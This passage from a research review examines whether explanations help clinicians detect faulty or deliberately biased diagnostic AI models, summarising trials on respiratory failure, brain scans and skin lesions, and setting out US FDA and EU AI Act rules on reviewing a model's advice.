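| Is the medical reasoning sound? | Yes | No |
| Would the model still predict pneumonia with the text but no shadow? | No, which is wrong | Yes, which is right |

Only the last question favours the true explanation, but one question of this kind is not enough. Covering the text leaves that model's score unchanged because the model then relies on the shadow, so a radiologist given the true explanation would probably predict a change and be wrong. The test therefore needs several altered images for each patient, including some with both signs missing.

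The pathways should come from consecutive patients or a random sample, not a list of the best. Researchers would have to include features that nobody could describe and count them as failures. They could more often sample features that contribute heavily to the output, since errors in those matter most, but they would have to set the sampling rule before seeing any descriptions.

The false explanations, or decoys, need as much care as the true ones. A decoy could be the pathway of another patient with the same diagnosis, or a true pathway with one step replaced by a plausible alternative. For a network like P-NET, it could be the ranking from a copy trained on shuffled labels. Decoys should match the real pathways in length and style, and there must be enough of them to estimate how often doctors accept them. Doctors who accept 90 per cent of real pathways but also 80 per cent of decoys are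 distinguishing poorly between the two.

Doctors can often guess what a model will do from medical knowledge alone, so a comparison group should make the same predictions without any explanation. The most informative cases are those in which the model's behavior departs from medical knowledge. PatWay-Net would be a good model to start with, because its terms are known exactly. Clinicians could see either its real curve for age or a decoy that rises with age, and then predict whether the score goes up or down when only a patient's age changes, from 60 to 85. Running the model gives the correct answer, and clinicians who saw the decoy should get it wrong, even though the decoy is more believable than the real curve.

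## Whether clinicians catch a faulty model when shown an explanation

The physicians in the previous section gave lower ratings to a planted error, but they were rating explanations and had no patient to diagnose. A clinician might recognise a bad explanation and still accept the model's prediction. Testing this requires a model with a known fault, clinicians making diagnoses, and a comparison group that sees the same predictions without explanations. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with all three.

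### Acute respiratory failure and a biased model

The trial included 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read vignettes (short case descriptions) of patients with acute respiratory failure. The vignettes included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged the likelihood that each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

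According to The Hospitalist, the first two of the nine vignettes had no AI prediction and measured each clinician's baseline accuracy. The next six came with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that Jabbour and colleagues had deliberately biased. The last came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the predictions alone and 226 to also see explanations drawn on the image.

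At least some of these explanations did show the fault. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant information such as low bone density in patients over 80. Low bone density is a sign of age and does little to explain why a patient cannot breathe.

Baseline accuracy was 73.0 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 68.3 to 77.8). The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with intervals in brackets.

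| | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the difference was not significant (interval −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. This conclusion is a little too strong, because the interval includes a benefit of 7 points, which would be more than half the loss. Judging by the width of the interval, the trial had a good chance of detecting a benefit only if it was about 7 points or more. Detecting a benefit half that size would take roughly four times as many clinicians.

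Explanations barely narrowed the gap in clinicians' accuracy between the sound and biased models, which was 14.2 points without explanations and 13.5 with them. The gap should have narrowed more if explanations had helped clinicians tell the two models apart. Most of the small benefit with the biased model (bottom row) also appeared with the sound model (top row), which had no planted fault to find.

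### Brain scans and the cost of ignoring good advice

Doctors can also lose accuracy by rejecting a model's correct predictions. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 readers from 10 countries to look for bleeding in 50 head scans. Each reader assessed every scan under three conditions, in separate sessions: unaided, with the model's prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan.

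*The Lancet Digital Health* has since published the trial. Yesil (2026) reports in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* that 50 of the readers were radiologists and 75 were other physicians or trainees, and that the advice was right in 80 per cent of cases. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with unaided reading (interval 1.49 to 2.28). A reader who was right 80 per cent of the time unaided would therefore be right 88 per cent of the time with such advice.

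This odds ratio covers only correct advice and combines the effect of the annotations with that of the prediction, so it does not show whether annotations help readers reject a wrong prediction. Gaube and colleagues do report that annotations made readers less likely to ignore good advice and improved their performance, particularly on difficult scans with a bleed.

Their main conclusion is that under-reliance (rejecting correct advice) did more harm than over-reliance (following incorrect advice). The mix of cases may explain part of this. With 40 correct predictions and 10 incorrect ones, a reader who rejects 10 per cent of the correct advice and follows 30 per cent of the incorrect advice makes four errors from under-reliance and three from over-reliance, despite being three times as likely to err when the model is wrong. Over-reliance could do more harm in a hospital whose model had developed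 a systematic fault.

Under-reliance also occurs outside brain scans. *Calibrating Reliance* (2026) tested more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee scans and heart traces. Advice raised average accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and ignoring good advice was more common than following bad advice.

### Skin disease and persuasive text

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of explanation and reported results separately for right and wrong predictions. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a different title. In one experiment, 623 members of the public each judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The model classified 10 of the 12 correctly. The table gives the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the model's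 advice.

| Shown with the prediction | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images with the predicted label | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Text written by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The explanations that helped most when the model was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Compared with showing the prediction alone, text explanations raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects held for other models, text explanations would raise average accuracy whenever the model was right more than about 58 per cent of the time. A developer who measured only average accuracy would therefore choose the most persuasive explanation, even if it made people worse at noticing errors.

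The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task: naming up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph. Without help, their first answer was right only 11.5 per cent of the time, and the model's advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. When the model's prediction was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that doctors resist the model's mistakes.

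The physicians' low unaided accuracy makes that conclusion doubtful. Each physician saw about 2.5 wrong predictions, or about 380 in total. If the physicians were right about 11.5 per cent of those images unaided, only about 44 answers could change from right to wrong, split between four kinds of explanation. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the model's wrong diagnosis would not affect the accuracy figure. Counting how often physicians adopted the model's diagnosis would have been a better test.

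The study's measure of deference has a similar problem. It classes participants as deferential if they never gave a correct answer when the model was wrong. At 11.5 per cent accuracy, about three-quarters of physicians would meet that definition by chance even if they ignored the model. Xu and colleagues also found more deferential participants among 320 medical students than among the physicians, but the result would be the same if the students just knew less.

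One apparent benefit of the text was that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with it than without AI (a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08), even when the model was wrong. A doctor who feels unsure may order another test, but a study based on a single photograph cannot measure that.

### Three ways to miss a fault

An explanation can fail because it does not show the fault, because the clinician does not understand what it shows, or because the clinician sees the fault and follows the model anyway. A more faithful explanation method might fix the first problem, and a clearer display or training for clinicians might fix the second. The third may require a change in how clinicians work with the model.

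Diagnostic accuracy doesn't show which of these failures occurred. It can also be high when no clinician has noticed that the model is faulty, because a doctor who already knows that a patient has heart failure will reject "pneumonia" whatever the explanation looks like. Researchers would need to measure each step separately.

| Reason for failure | Measurement |
|---|---|
| The explanation did not show the fault | How often it marks a fault that the researchers planted, checked without clinicians |
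| The clinician did not understand it | How often clinicians can name what the model relied on and predict its output when that changes |
| The clinician saw the fault and deferred | How often those who named the fault still replaced a correct answer with the model's wrong one |

Suppose a biased model makes 100 wrong predictions about patients whom the clinicians had diagnosed correctly on their own. The explanation fails to mark the fault in 20 cases. It marks the fault in the other 80, but clinicians don't name it in 50 of those, and in 12 of the 30 where they do, they switch to the model's answer anyway. Clinicians therefore catch the fault and keep the right answer in 18 cases and fail in 82. Perfectly faithful explanations would prevent at most 20 of those failures, and probably fewer, since clinicians would misunderstand some of the new explanations too.

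For the third measurement, clinicians must first answer unaided, because otherwise nobody can tell whether they switched. Xu and colleagues also recommend this order in practice, because seeing the model's answer first can anchor the clinician's own. Among physicians who received text, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer first. But the order did not significantly affect final accuracy.

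Asking clinicians to name the fault could make them look for one. One solution is to question half of them before they decide and half afterwards, then compare their diagnoses. Gaube and colleagues had some readers think aloud and tracked some readers' eye movements. Both methods can show what readers noticed without asking them about a fault.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), intensive care physicians examined a mannequin in six simulated cases of sepsis and prescribed fluids and a vasopressor after receiving safe or unsafe AI advice. If a physician never looks at the explanation for an unsafe dose, its content cannot have helped. But eye tracking alone cannot show whether a physician who did look understood the explanation, because a long look could mean either understanding or confusion.

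Another approach is to replace the explanation without telling the clinicians, as *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) did in 10 cases. Clinicians chose an insulin dose on their own, then saw the model's dose, and then saw an explanation in which the researchers had shuffled the reasons and their contributions. If clinicians respond the same way to shuffled explanations as to real ones, they are not using the content. This version of the test was fairly easy for clinicians, because experts had checked that none of the shuffled explanations resembled a rare but plausible case.

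Clinicians may defer to a model partly for reasons unrelated to AI. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) included a condition in which intensive care doctors saw information from other clinicians instead of a model. If doctors follow a colleague's bad advice as often as a model's, explaining the model better is unlikely to fully solve the problem.

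In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, the bone-density example suggests that the first failure was not the only one. The accuracy figures do not show whether clinicians missed what the highlighted bones implied, or understood it and trusted the model anyway. In the skin study, the first failure was built into the text. A language model wrote it to justify whatever the classifier had predicted, so it could not reveal the classifier's real reasons. When the classifier wrongly labelled an unusual mole a melanoma, the reason given was that the mole's two halves did not match, which was a plausible reason for suspicion but did not help explain the classifier's error.

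### Whether a sparse pathway would do better

Most of these explanations were heatmaps, annotations or text added after the prediction, so the results may not apply to sparse pathways. *Beyond Explainability* (Hackstadt, 2026) argues more generally that methods applied afterwards only estimate a model's reasoning and can make wrong answers more convincing, whereas bias and shortcuts are easy to see in a model that is interpretable by design.

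The objection is strongest for the first failure. A heatmap of a brain scan can highlight the temporal lobe even when the network used only the brain's outline, whereas a faithful pathway would show that it used the outline. Such a pathway might also reduce the second failure. A clinician who sees highlighted bones on a chest X-ray has to infer that the model is using bone density as a sign of age. A pathway from "low bone density" to "pneumonia" would show the model's use of bone density directly, provided the labels were right. Labels have often been wrong or too broad, even in models much simpler than a clinical one.

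There is less reason to expect a pathway to prevent deference. It could even make deference more likely, because a chain of named steps resembles a written argument more than a heatmap does, and written arguments persuaded the public most. This is only a possibility, since physicians did not show the same pattern in the skin study.

The little direct evidence is not encouraging. The small sparse BagNet study found no sign that boxes based on the model's own scores helped ophthalmologists notice its errors. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) also tested a model with a built-in explanation. The model estimates the age of a fetus by comparing a scan with stored examples. Clinicians varied in how they trusted and relied on it, so an average could hide some who benefited and others who did worse.

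Explanations that look more like a doctor's reasoning have not clearly improved diagnosis either. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), the model's predictions alone raised clinicians' average accuracy from 66.2 to 72.3 per cent, and adding explanations produced no significant further gain (p = 0.34). *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reports a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with predictions, then to 88.5 per cent when heatmaps were added, but the second increase was not significant. Neither comparison separates out the cases in which the model was wrong, where an auditable explanation should matter most.

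Researchers could settle much of this by repeating Jabbour and colleagues' trial with a third group of clinicians, who would see a pathway that ablation had already shown to contain the planted fault. This would rule out the first failure, so any remaining harm would have to come from the other two. Detecting a benefit of 3 or 4 points would probably take well over 1,000 clinicians. The new trial could also make faults rarer. Half of the predictions in the original came from the biased model, and a clinician who meets one fault a month may be much less alert.

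### US and EU rules on reviewing a model's advice

Under US law, some software that clinicians can check is exempt from regulation as a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued on 29 January, lists four conditions for this exemption. One is that the software is intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them. The FDA recommends providing a plain-language description of the method, data and validation results, and relevant patient information, but says developers may need usability testing only "in some cases". A developer could therefore meet the condition without showing that clinicians catch any errors. The guidance addresses over-reliance by excluding software for urgent decisions from the exemption, which would presumably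 rule out a sepsis alarm. Another condition excludes software that analyses medical images or genetic sequences, so a chest X-ray classifier, and probably a clinical version of P-NET, would be regulated as a device however clear its pathways were.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, remain aware of over-reliance and override the system. It sets no minimum rate for catching faults. People affected by certain decisions, such as those based on emergency triage software, have a separate right to an explanation, which is not meant as a tool for clinicians. Under a July 2026 amendment, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The National Law Review lists medical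 devices among those products. The requirements for them could still change, because the European Commission may limit the Act where other laws impose similar requirements, as SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains.
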